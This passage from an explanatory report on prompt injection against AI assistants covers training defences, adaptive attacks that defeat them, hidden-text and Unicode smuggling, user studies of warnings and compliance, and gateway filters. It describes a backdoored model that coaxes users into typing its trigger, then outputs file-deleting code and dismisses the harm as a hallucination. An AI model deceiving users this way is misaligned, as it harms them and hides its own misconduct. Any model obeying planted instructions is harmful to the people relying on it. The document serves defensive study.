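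Yi and colleagues had more success when they put the document in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request, with a reminder, in the current turn. GPT-4's rate on summaries fell from 39.2% to 18.1%. The two studies used different attacks, so their results don't conflict, but neither method made summaries safe.

StruQ and SecAlign are two well-known training methods that change the model itself. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes both in detail. They reserve special markers to separate the trusted instruction from the data. A filter removes any copies of those markers from incoming text, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary by typing them.

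StruQ trains a model on two sets of examples. In the first, the model follows a legitimate instruction in the trusted part of the prompt. In the second, the data also contain an instruction, and the correct reply ignores it and does the original task. SecAlign instead gives the model pairs of replies and trains it to prefer the one that follows the trusted instruction.

These methods work very well against attacks like those in their training. *StruQ* (2024) reports a 0% attack success rate on its own test attacks and on BIPIA's, with no loss of usefulness. Yi and colleagues' training method, which also marks where the data begin and end, reduced the success rate of attacks on summaries from about 21% to 0.4% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

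The same StruQ evaluation also took a model trained with BIPIA's method and tested it on attacks from a different collection. Simple orders to ignore the earlier instructions succeeded 54% of the time. This may be because BIPIA's planted instructions came from a different distribution than the users' legitimate ones, so the model could learn to ignore instructions that looked like BIPIA's attacks rather than any instruction in the data. StruQ draws both kinds from the same distribution, so the model can tell them apart only by their position.

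Some commercial models have similar training, such as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank the developer's and user's instructions above anything in retrieved text. GPT-4o-mini has this training, but existing attacks still reached a success value of 0.68 against it on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, according to an evaluation that Narisetty and colleagues cite. The benchmark scores replies, so the result is relevant to summaries, although GPT-4o-mini is small and now old.

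### Attacks designed against the training

A defence tested only on old attacks may fail once an attacker knows how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks designed around how each one works. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two of the twelve were meant only to stop jailbreaks, and several others were separate filters, which the model's training does not affect.

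In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote candidate texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. In one version, a language model proposed the texts and learned from its scores. In another, the program kept the best texts and varied them. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in an online contest.

StruQ is the most relevant case, because its test measures whether the model prints a phrase the attacker chose. Nasr and colleagues got the model to do so in every case they tried. In one successful attack, they disguised the text as a system message stating that the software receiving the answer needed a validation word on the first line. The model had learned to ignore instructions in the data, but it followed one that looked like a technical requirement of the user's task.

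Pandya and colleagues tested a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and knows everything else in the prompt. A mechanism called attention determines how much each word in a language model's input affects the next word it writes. Their program searched for short strings of characters that shift attention from the rest of the prompt to the planted instruction. With up to 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) added around the instruction, the attack had success rates of 75% and 57% against two models trained with SecAlign. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge of the prompt is often unrealistic, and a criminal cannot get the weights of a closed commercial model.

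| Defence | What the test scored | Known attacks | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | A chosen phrase in the reply | 0% | All cases tried |
| SecAlign | Attacker's chosen text in the reply | Close to 0% | 57% and 75% |
| MetaSecAlign (a successor to SecAlign) | Actions by an agent | 2% | 96% |
| Reminders and markers in the prompt | Actions by an agent | As low as 1% | Above 95% |

These results are strong evidence against relying on a published rate near zero, but they don't show how often ordinary attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A trained model may still stop the clumsy attempts that make up much of a bulk campaign.

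On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants together broke every case. The contestants didn't need access to the model's weights, and some had only limited feedback from the system. A fraudster with an account on the same assistant could work in much the same way, which makes attacks outside the laboratory more plausible.

### Why a false fact is harder to train away

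This kind of training depends on a difference between the user's request and the planted instructions. A planted false fact, such as a visible but wrong account number, contains no instructions, so that difference is absent.

In Liu and colleagues' notation, the attacker omits the instruction sᵉ and puts only the false statement xᵉ in the document. The user's instruction sᵗ is then the only instruction in the prompt, so even a model that perfectly separates instructions from data reports xᵉ as part of its task.

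Changing the training examples would not easily fix this. To teach a model to ignore a planted instruction, developers pair the compromised document with the reply the model would have given without the attack. For the bookkeeper's email, that reply would leave out the new account number. But a real supplier's email about a real change of bank can have exactly the same wording, so a model that sees only the email would either omit real changes or pass on fraudulent ones. To tell them apart, it would need evidence from outside the email, such as the supplier's existing record.

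Search assistants have the same problem with websites. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) describes an experiment with two invented sites, an "official" one and a phishing copy that went online about three weeks later. The copy reused text and images from the first site and imitated its design. The study concludes that an attacker can make a single page pass as the official site when the material is newly published. An assistant searching for a new company may find few older pages that contradict the copy.

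Attackers can also write text that falls between an instruction and a fact. "Tell the user to call this number" is an order to the model, while "Customers whose accounts are affected should call this number" is advice to customers. A summary of either might tell the user to call. If training makes models better at ignoring orders, attackers will probably use more text written as advice to customers, and a benchmark containing only orders would miss the change.

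### When the model itself is compromised

All the attacks described so far use a malicious document and assume that the model is trustworthy. *The Invitation Trap* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that comes from the model instead. The model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a certain trigger appears in the input. In most backdoor attacks the attacker supplies the trigger, but here the model persuades the user to type it.

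The attack takes several turns:

1. The user asks for something, such as help with a program, and the model gives a correct answer.
2. The model ends its answer by offering an improvement that uses a particular tool or technique. The name of that tool becomes the trigger.
3. The user accepts the offer and mentions the name.
4. The model's next answer contains the harmful content, for example code that deletes files.

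If the user complains, the model apologises, calls the mistake a hallucination and promises not to repeat it.

Wang and colleagues measured the attack in two stages on DeepSeek-V3.2. In the first, another language model played 200 users with different personalities and levels of expertise, and 78.9% accepted the offer within five turns. In the second, the compromised model produced the harmful content in 92.7% of cases where the trigger appeared. Multiplying the two gives the headline result:

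0.789 × 0.927 = 0.731, or 73.1%

Without the model's suggestion, only 22% of the simulated users happened to type the trigger, so most of the attack's success came from the suggestion, at least with simulated users. It is less clear how real people would respond. All the simulated novices accepted the suggestion, compared with 79.1% of the experts and 57.6% of the "generalists". The researchers wrote the generalists to be less open to new ideas than the experts, which partly explains the pattern.

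As a check, the researchers looked at 2,958 real conversations in which ChatGPT had made a suggestion containing a specific keyword. Nearly half of the users accepted it. The suggestions were not part of an attack, so this result shows that people often accept a model's offer, but not that they would run dangerous code. Neither figure measures whether users act on harmful content, since the 73.1% covers only how often that content reaches a simulated user.

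Wang and colleagues put the backdoor in the prompt, with eight examples of how to behave, rather than training it into the model. This makes the experiment more like the false "Plus 5.6" custom GPT than a model with poisoned weights. The method failed on GPT-5.1, which left out the harmful step and gave harmless code. Qwen-3.5-Plus sometimes identified the plan as malicious and refused, but when the researchers replaced the file deletion with an endless loop, it produced the harmful code 85.3% of the time.

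Training a model to distrust documents doesn't protect against this attack, because the harmful advice doesn't have to come from a document. One proposed defense replaces the user's acceptance with a standard sentence, "Go ahead with your suggestion", so that the trigger word never reaches the model. This stopped every attack tested, but a backdoor triggered by the acceptance itself would still work.

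## How often do people notice, and how often do they act?

In experiments, most people fail to notice that someone has manipulated their assistant, and some follow its advice even when they doubt it. None of these experiments showed people a false security alert with a number to call. Participants instead changed security settings, installed an app, gave money or answered quiz questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about P(act | read, relay), the third factor in the four-step chain.

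### What 303 people noticed

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a platform where people do office and everyday tasks with the help of AI agents that the researchers have compromised. They recruited 303 participants through the online recruitment service Prolific. Each participant did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes.

| Task | What the attack did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Put an odd spelling of "University" in a letter |
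| Choose a job candidate | Credited one candidate with false strengths |
| Write a medical report | Raised a patient's depression score to a dangerous level |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misled the agent through a comment in the code |
| Answer a question from the web | Disabled the search tool and had the agent invent citations |
| Suggest a software library | Recommended a malicious package |
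| Book a health appointment and a flight | Copied health details into the flight booking |
| Reply to emails | Sent personal data to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Compare ways to travel | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. To count as having identified the attack, a participant also had to describe how it worked.

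Each participant had one of three kinds of warning. The static notice appeared once, at the start, like a cookie banner. The persistent reminder was a small icon and warning next to every reply. The interrupting alert was a dialog that appeared when the output was suspicious and blocked work until the participant acknowledged it. The table gives the share of attacks that participants noticed.

| Warning | All participants | Technical experts | Others |
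|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer participants could explain what was wrong. They identified the attack in 2.7% of cases with the static notice and, apparently, 17.2% with the interrupting alert, though the paper at one point calls both figures perception rates. Only 24% of those who got the static notice noticed it. Even with the alert, which gave them a direct reason to check the output, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of cases.

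Experts did slightly worse than other participants under every warning. None of them noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's work and assume that the agent is working honestly. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. With the static notice, the gap between experts and others is only about 1.2 standard errors, even if one treats each person's three tasks as independent, so it could easily be chance. The two groups also faced different mixes of attacks, because Li and colleagues gave the software and medical tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave people no visible protection, which is a problem for companies that rely on their developers to spot harmful commands.

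People who felt sure they could spot problems in AI output did no better than the rest, noticing 8.0% of attacks against 8.9%. Those who had little trust in the agent during the task noticed 23.2%, against 7.0% for those who trusted it more. Li and colleagues treat low trust as a cause of noticing, but people reported their trust after the task, and noticing something odd would have lowered it.

Compared with the static notice, the alert raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a reader can see an odd spelling at once but has to look up a fare elsewhere. The explanation makes sense, but the alert group had only about 20 people per task, so 15% is three people and 50%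 is ten. If it is right, an alert would do little for the bookkeeper, who can check a new account number only by contacting the supplier.

Knowing that a task was risky did little to help participants notice an attack. They rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time.

### When a warning reassures people

Some participants trusted AI agents more after seeing the warnings, most often those who had missed the attacks and had received the persistent reminder or the interrupting alert. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These users apparently took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them.

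Li and colleagues conclude that people accept interruptions as a worthwhile safeguard, because participants with the alert rated the experience as the most pleasant. But the high rating, 4.59 out of 5, came from participants who had the alert and still noticed no attack. Those who had noticed one gave an average of 3.96.

The interrupting alert could lose its benefit if it reassures people who notice nothing. Suppose that people who notice an attack never act on it, and that a fraction *a* of the others do. The share who act is then 0.914*a* with the static notice and 0.75*a* with the alert, so the alert reduces the number of victims by 18% if *a* stays the same. But if reassurance raises *a* from 10% with the static notice to 12.2% with the alert, the benefit disappears. The alert could also prevent more harm than this calculation suggests, because some people might cancel what they were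 doing without reporting anything unusual. The study did not measure *a*.

### Limits of the noticing study

No HAT-Lab task involved calling a phone number, making a payment or giving up a password. The malicious package comes closest to a harmful command, but participants only had to get a library suggestion. The 8.6% figure does not mean that 91.4% of people would obey a false alert, because someone can miss the manipulation and still not act, or notice it and act anyway.

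Every task contained an attack, so the study didn't measure how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong. This makes the warnings harder to compare, because a reminder next to every reply might make people answer "unsure" more often whether or not there is an attack, and that would count as noticing. The rise in correct explanations, from 2.7% to 17.2%, suggests that the effect isn't only general wariness.

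The paper also contradicts itself about the size of the groups. Its methods section reports random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The results evidently use the unequal groups, because only those reproduce the overall noticing rate of 14.1%:

(183 × 8.6 + 60 × 20.0 + 60 × 25.0) / 303 = 14.1

Equal groups would give 17.8%. Random assignment with equal chances would practically never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. The groups could have differed in more than their warnings if, for example, the researchers recruited them at different times. The difference between the persistent reminder and the interrupting alert is only about one standard error. The data favour a visible warning over a notice at the start, but they don't establish that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

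### Following harmful security advice

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had fifteen people in a Canadian laboratory set up a Windows computer with the help of a security chatbot. The participants knew Windows but were not security professionals. The researchers told them that an employer had sent them a new laptop for working from home and that the study was about how useful the chatbot was. The five tasks were choosing a password, setting up a firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive and setting the screen lock.

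The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four letters, opening two risky network ports or turning off the screen lock. Participants changed real settings on a virtual machine, so the researchers could compare what people did with what they said.

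Participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks by following the harmful advice. Eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which implies that they followed it in about 20 tasks. The count of 16 probably leaves out tasks where someone followed the advice but did not think they had finished. Participants therefore followed the harmful advice in between half and two-thirds of the tasks.

People often followed advice that they distrusted. With the harmful chatbot, they expressed distrust in 17 cases and trust in 11. One participant followed the firewall instructions because they had no experience with firewalls, but wrote, "I have little confidence in their correctness". This is strong evidence that noticing a problem is not enough to protect people. A person who has doubts but doesn't know what else to do may still follow the expert's advice.

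Trust also depended on the subject of the advice. Most participants distrusted the advice to turn off the screen lock, because they could picture somebody walking up to the computer. Most believed the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is bad practice but sounded like extra protection. Participants also trusted the chatbot more when its directions matched the buttons on their screen. A ClickFix lure could benefit from this, since its steps for opening a Windows dialog are accurate and only the command is harmful.

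Several features of the experiment probably raised compliance. Participants had instructions to finish each task based on the chatbot's advice, had no internet access to check it, and faced no consequences for mistakes. But much of the advice contradicted what people know about security, which probably lowered compliance. A false warning about a stolen password instead relies on that knowledge, because a user who calls the number it gives believes they are being careful. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

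### Installing an app, giving money and changing an answer

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models could do the work of romance fraudsters. Over seven days, each of 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was a language model instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners succeeded with 18% (about four).

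The comparison between the two partners is weak. They recommended different apps, the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The 46% is more useful as evidence that people will install software because a chat partner suggests it. But these volunteers had spent a week getting to know that partner, and the researchers had told them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day.

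*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on action. In it, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with an AI about something neutral. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

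The AI was thus more than three times as effective, but this ratio overstates the result's relevance to fraud. Calling a phone number is a yes-or-no decision, so the closer comparison is the share of people who gave anything, which was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. Most of the AI's advantage came from donors giving more. The stakes were also very small, the charity was real, and the researchers found no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

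Another of their experiments suggests why the AI did so well. In conversations about political issues, it wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words at human speed, its advantage over trained debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. A warning at the end of an email summary is only one or two sentences long, so it can't persuade by volume. The result is more relevant to attacks like the one on Bing Chat, where the assistant kept returning to its goal during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

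Experience with an inaccurate assistant protects people only if they learn that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer difficult questions about physics, probability and other subjects, then discuss five of them with an assistant and answer again. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an assistant that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

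The bookkeeper is like the people without feedback, because the bookkeeper may not learn that the account was false until the real supplier asks for the money, weeks after the summary. In the same series of experiments, a conversation was considerably more persuasive than a single line stating the assistant's answer. A warning in a summary is more like the single line, unless the user asks the assistant about it.

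The table compares the acts in these experiments with ringing a number from a false security alert.

| Study | Similar to a false alert | Different from a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| Lit and colleagues | An AI assistant gives security advice, and people change settings | The task instructions tell people to use the advice |
| Gressel and colleagues | People install software at a chat partner's request | The partner poses as a human friend for a week |
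| Hackenburg and colleagues | People part with money after a chat | They give pennies to a real charity, unsure who is asking |
| Jones and colleagues | An assistant argues for something false | People only change a quiz answer |

### Warnings on email and web pages

Researchers can test a warning more directly in email, by sending a realistic message and counting the clicks. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) describes a phishing test that showed a security cue to some participants but not others. Without the cue, 46 of the 94 people who opened the email clicked its link (49%), compared with 32 of 86 with the cue (37%). The difference of 12 percentage points is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

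A cue like this is passive, meaning it sits on the screen and the user can ignore it. The browser's address bar has the same weakness. *Look Before You Leap* (2020), a study of web browsing in virtual reality, began by asking participants how they knew they were on the right website. Three said they sometimes checked the address, particularly for banking. Another three judged by the page's content, which a phishing site copies. No one mentioned protecting users as part of the browser's job. These are only a few interviews, but they show how a correct indicator can fail when users are thinking about something else and don't look at it, or don't know what it should show.

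People resist pressure better when they can see it. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, added manipulative designs to real shopping and travel websites and watched 29 people use them. Participants avoided overt tricks, such as guilt-inducing wording and fake reviews, more than 85% of the time. They avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time. A false security alert has elements of both kinds, because its urgency is easy to see but its real source, a stranger, is hidden.

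Warnings also become less effective when people see them too often. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which users frequently disregarded static notices because of "warning fatigue". False alarms can cause this even with a good detector. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 email summaries contain an attack, and that a detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless summaries. Users then see about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. Someone who dismisses every alert will be right 92% of the time, and so will learn to ignore alerts, including the nine real ones.

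People are more likely to start ignoring a reminder that appears next to every reply, because it looks the same whether or not the reply contains an attack. In HAT-Lab, people saw the reminder for less than half an hour and noticed 20% of attacks. The rate could be much lower after a month of daily use, but the study was too short to measure that. An alert that interrupts the user can stay rare if the software identifies suspicious output accurately. But a well-written false warning is hard to detect for the same reasons that it is hard for a model to ignore.

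### Is an assistant more persuasive than an email?

Li and colleagues, and CloudSEK in its ClickFix study, assume that people trust a message more from their assistant than from an email. This is plausible because the assistant has usually been right before, and its summary leaves out the clumsy formatting that might give a fraudulent email away. Dave Gaudreau's case fits this assumption, since he doubted the Facebook number until Meta AI confirmed it.

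Experiments give some support to the claim that people trust a sentence more when it comes from an AI assistant than when it comes in an email. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. But the advisors wrote their own messages, so participants may have trusted the AI more because it argued better, and the result is little evidence of how they would treat the same sentence from each source. The human advisors were also other participants, whereas a fraudulent email usually claims to come from a bank or a large company.

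Email is also more effective than the claim implies. In the 2018 phishing test, about half of the people who opened the email that lacked the cue clicked its link. That is close to the lower estimate for harmful advice in the experiment by Lit and colleagues. Clicking a link takes much less effort than changing a firewall, so the two figures aren't comparable, but they give no reason to assume that assistants have a large advantage over email.

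None of the studies discussed here sent people the same message through both an assistant and an email. A direct test would recruit people who use an assistant for their mail and give each of them the same false security notice, with the same telephone number, in one of four randomly chosen forms:

- the original email, with the sender's address visible
- an assistant's summary that gives the warning as its own
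- an assistant's summary that says the sender is making the claim
- a plain notice from the mail program, with no mention of AI

The researchers would own the telephone number and count the calls, and a recorded message would explain the test to callers. If the summary in the assistant's own voice produced more calls than the email, the other two forms would help explain why. If fewer people called when the assistant named the sender, that would suggest that hiding the source makes people more likely to call. If the plain notice produced as many calls as the summary, people would be trusting the vendor's interface and not the AI in particular. Another group should receive a genuine notice, because a format that makes people ignore every warning would also look safe in this test.

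Such an experiment needs many more people than most of the studies above had. It would need about 680 readers for each form of the false notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in calls from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level.

A study of how often people act should count everyone who received the attacker's email, including those who never opened it. An assistant that summarises the whole inbox shows the attacker's sentence to people who would have deleted the email unread. Even if the same words were no more persuasive in a summary, more people would read them, and more would act.

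## What can a gateway change before the user reads the reply?

A gateway can change the text the model reads and the reply the user sees. Deleting text people can't see would have stopped the Gemini email attack with little downside, but it doesn't stop attacks that put an instruction or a false fact in plain view. For those, the gateway has to check details in the reply, limit what an outsider's text can add to it, or show the user who wrote each part. All of these make a summary less convenient.

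### Removing text that nobody can see

Gemini relayed the false password warning because it read text that Gmail didn't display. Figueroa recommends removing or neutralising the styles that hide such text. *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (Lidzborski, 2026) proposes four layers of defence, drawing on three years of securing Gemini in Workspace. According to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a summary of Lidzborski's talk, the first layer passes the model only what the user can see.

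Filtering text with a list of forbidden styles is fast, but it misses some hidden text and deletes some visible text. For example, a rule against white letters removes text hidden on a white page, but also readable text on a dark banner. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes nine ways to hide text in web pages and PDFs, such as placing it behind an image, outside the edge of the page or in a font that displays every letter as a blank. A list that covers all nine could still miss new methods, which attackers have good reason to look for.

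Murray's program, also called PhantomLint, doesn't need to know how an attacker hid the text. It compares what the file contains with what the page displays:

1. It extracts the text of each block in the document.
2. It looks for passages that resemble known planted instructions, such as an order to ignore everything earlier.
3. If it finds one, it draws that part of the page as a picture and reads the picture with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of text into text.
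4. If the suspicious words are in the file but not in the picture, it reports a hidden instruction.

PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents he had collected, mostly CVs and academic papers, and flagged none of the six others whose instructions were visible. It wrongly flagged three of 3,257 papers from a machine-learning conference, a false-positive rate of 0.092%.

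PhantomLint's perfect score on real documents doesn't show how well it handles other wording, because Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for phrases much like the ones on the program's own list. The list has ten phrases, nearly all aimed at reviewers and recruiters, and none resembles a false notice about a stolen password.

A gateway could instead delete all text that doesn't appear in the picture, without using the list or judging whether the text is malicious. This would stop a hidden instruction however the attacker worded it. The main drawback is the delay. PhantomLint took an average of 44 seconds on the real documents, many of them CVs of a page or two, and 68 seconds on the conference papers. Murray ran a prototype on a 2021 laptop, so a company could make it much faster, but people expect an email summary within a few seconds. OCR also makes mistakes, which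 caused all three false alarms. The gateway should use the picture only to decide which of the original characters to keep, so that a misread digit doesn't end up in an invoice summary.

The user loses little when a gateway deletes hidden text, since their own copy of the email stays the same. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, a study of hidden text in email, found it far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Legitimate senders hide some content, such as tracking images and alternative layouts for phones, but a summary rarely needs either. Figueroa also suggests automatically isolating emails that contain hidden text, but this would disrupt users more because it would hold back some genuine newsletters.

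Cleaning also protects any AI filter that examines the email before the assistant does. When Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini the raw markup of a phishing email, it correctly classed the email as a request for action, but a few hidden words changed the answer to "Schedule Meeting". Criminals already use hidden text against filters in bulk. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such messages since April, in a campaign that promised gift cards and reward points. The senders weren't trying to instruct an assistant, but to do so they would only need to change the hidden words.

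### Characters with no shape

Stripping styles doesn't remove all hidden text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that most software doesn't display, and an attacker can write a sentence in them. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation whose title appears on the screen as "Meeting" but includes hidden text that Gemini reads to the user.

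The security company FireTail tested this method on several assistants. Cyber Security News reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. FireTail told Google on 18 September 2025, and Google decided to take no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which is the kind of harm a relayed instruction does.

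FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports that a related trick, which hides text behind an emoji, still worked on Gemini in January 2026 and on Grok at the second attempt. It failed on the other four assistants tested, including ChatGPT and Claude. FireTail sells monitoring for such attacks, but its results also show that some vendors had already solved the problem. Ordinary software can recognise these characters by their Unicode numbers and delete them almost instantly. It only has to keep the ones used in real emoji, such as the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

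The simplest way around all this cleaning is to write the instruction in ordinary visible text. People ask for a summary because they don't want to read the whole email, so they may not notice a sentence at the bottom of a long thread. The cleaning also doesn't remove a false account number that is in plain view.

### Scanning the reply

Attackers can hide instructions in many places in the input, so a gateway can also check the assistant's output. Figueroa recommends scanning Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or suppressing any matches. iTnews reports that CloudSEK would also scan for patterns of commands that deliver ransomware. The gateway should check for bank details as well.

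The attacker has less freedom in the reply than in the email. An instruction to the model can be in code or in a rare language because the model can still follow it, which Lidzborski gives as a reason input filters fail. But the reply has to make sense to a person, so a program can usually find a phone number that the user could recognise and dial. An attacker can still write the digits as words, spread them over two sentences, or plant the number on the web and have the reply tell the user to search for a support line.

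Harmless replies contain the same things as malicious ones, which is a harder problem. A supplier's signature includes a phone number, and a bank's genuine fraud warning includes a phone number, an account and a reason to hurry.

Suppose an assistant writes one million summaries and ten of them contain an attack. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless summaries. The table gives the expected counts, rounded.

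| | Attacks | Harmless summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 989,990 |

Only about one in a thousand flagged summaries is an attack. If the gateway withholds them all, 10,000 readers lose a harmless summary to protect nine or ten from an attack. Checking each flagged summary for one minute would take employees about 167 hours. Even at the false-alarm rate that Murray measured on conference papers, the filter would flag 920 harmless summaries, or 97 for each attack it caught. For half of the flagged summaries to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000.

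Google had this problem when it searched a large archive of web pages for planted instructions. It reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", mostly from research papers, blog posts and security articles that discussed prompt injection. Google used Gemini and human reviewers to filter these out, according to SecurityWeek. That works for a study, but not for a gateway that has to check a million summaries while readers wait.

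A second language model could assess the meaning of a reply better than a pattern can, but attackers can write instructions for that model too. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested models that detect phishing websites and found that instructions planted in the sites could mislead even state-of-the-art models. This attack would be harder if the second model read only the reply, not the email, because any instructions to it would have to appear in the reply, where the user could also see them.

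Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the 1% that still work. He is writing about leaks of private data, where one success can be enough. Against bulk fraud, a filter that stops most lures protects most of the people they target until somebody finds a wording that passes and sends it to everyone.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the gateway responds to it. People learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. Willison underrates this harm when he suggests that a model could warn users about possible copy-and-paste attacks, and that it could be overly cautious because a needless warning does little damage.

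Removing only the suspicious detail seems better. The gateway could replace a phone number with a note that the email contains one. A reader who needs the number could open the email, so a false alarm would add only one click. In the Gemini case, the reader would open the email and find no number, because the attacker had hidden it. If the number is visible, the reader at least sees it in a stranger's email rather than in a message that seems to come from Google.

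### Whose number is it?

A gateway with a verified directory of contact details can check whether a number in the reply belongs to the organisation named beside it. It extracts the number and the name, looks up the name and compares the listed number with the one in the reply. This check is narrower than filtering for replies that look like attacks, and it has a factual answer.

In the same invented example, suppose each of the 10,000 harmless flagged summaries contains a phone number. The directory confirms 9,000 of them, 980 belong to unlisted organisations, and 20 conflict with the directory because its listing is out of date. Suppose also that eight of the attacks claim to come from a listed company but give a different number. That makes 28 conflicts, and more than a quarter of them are attacks, compared with one in a thousand flags before. The gateway can therefore reasonably remove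 conflicting numbers without asking anyone. It can let the 9,000 confirmed numbers through and mark the rest as unverified, or remove those too if it follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse anything that no rule permits.

The directory also works against false facts, which input cleaning and instruction detectors miss. The gateway checks a phone number against the listing whether the number came from a hidden instruction, came from a poisoned web page or was made up by the model. An entry can also record that a company has no telephone support, which was the right answer for Swiggy's and Facebook's customers.

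The directory's entries should come from the companies themselves, after they prove that they control their official websites. They must not come from a web search. Fraudsters have put false numbers on government and university sites, so agreement among several pages proves little. In the bookkeeper's office, the entries should come from the accounts department's own list of suppliers. Such an entry is an endorsement backed by independent information, which the user of an ordinary summary doesn't have.

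Lit and colleagues similarly suggest giving people a "knowledge anchor", such as the company's security policies on a trusted internal server, so that they can check what a chatbot tells them. A gateway could do the check itself, which would help people who wouldn't think to. *Clouding the Mirror* proposes a defence that includes checking websites against an approved list. There appears to be no published test of using a directory to check phone numbers in an assistant's replies.

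Keeping such a directory current costs money, and small businesses will often be missing from it. Fraudsters will try to get their numbers into it by registering a company with a similar name or asking to "correct" a real company's entry. They can also avoid the comparison by naming no company and writing only "our security team", which puts the number in the unverified group.

Two other checks on links resemble a directory and are easier to run, but they do less. Google's Safe Browsing service lists dangerous sites, so it can only stop an address that somebody has already reported, and a fraudster can get a new one in minutes. Lidzborski's proposals include "link grounding", which removes any address that appears in the reply but not in the source material. This catches addresses the model invented but misses the attacker's, because that address is in the email.

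A directory works poorly for commands because legitimate commands vary so much. A gateway could instead remove runnable commands from every summary of an outsider's text. Few people would miss them in email, but programmers would notice immediately because they often ask an assistant to explain installation instructions.

### Letting an email fill in only a form

A gateway can avoid judging text by letting untrusted text contribute only certain kinds of answer. In Willison's original design, if the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, ordinary software can confirm that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. In a later pattern that Willison describes, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether the file is relevant.

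Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed the idea and measured it. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. They built three assistants, each with and without this restriction:

- The shopping assistant reads product reviews. For each review, the quarantined model returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The assistant uses the medians.
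- The calendar assistant arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model returns a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots.
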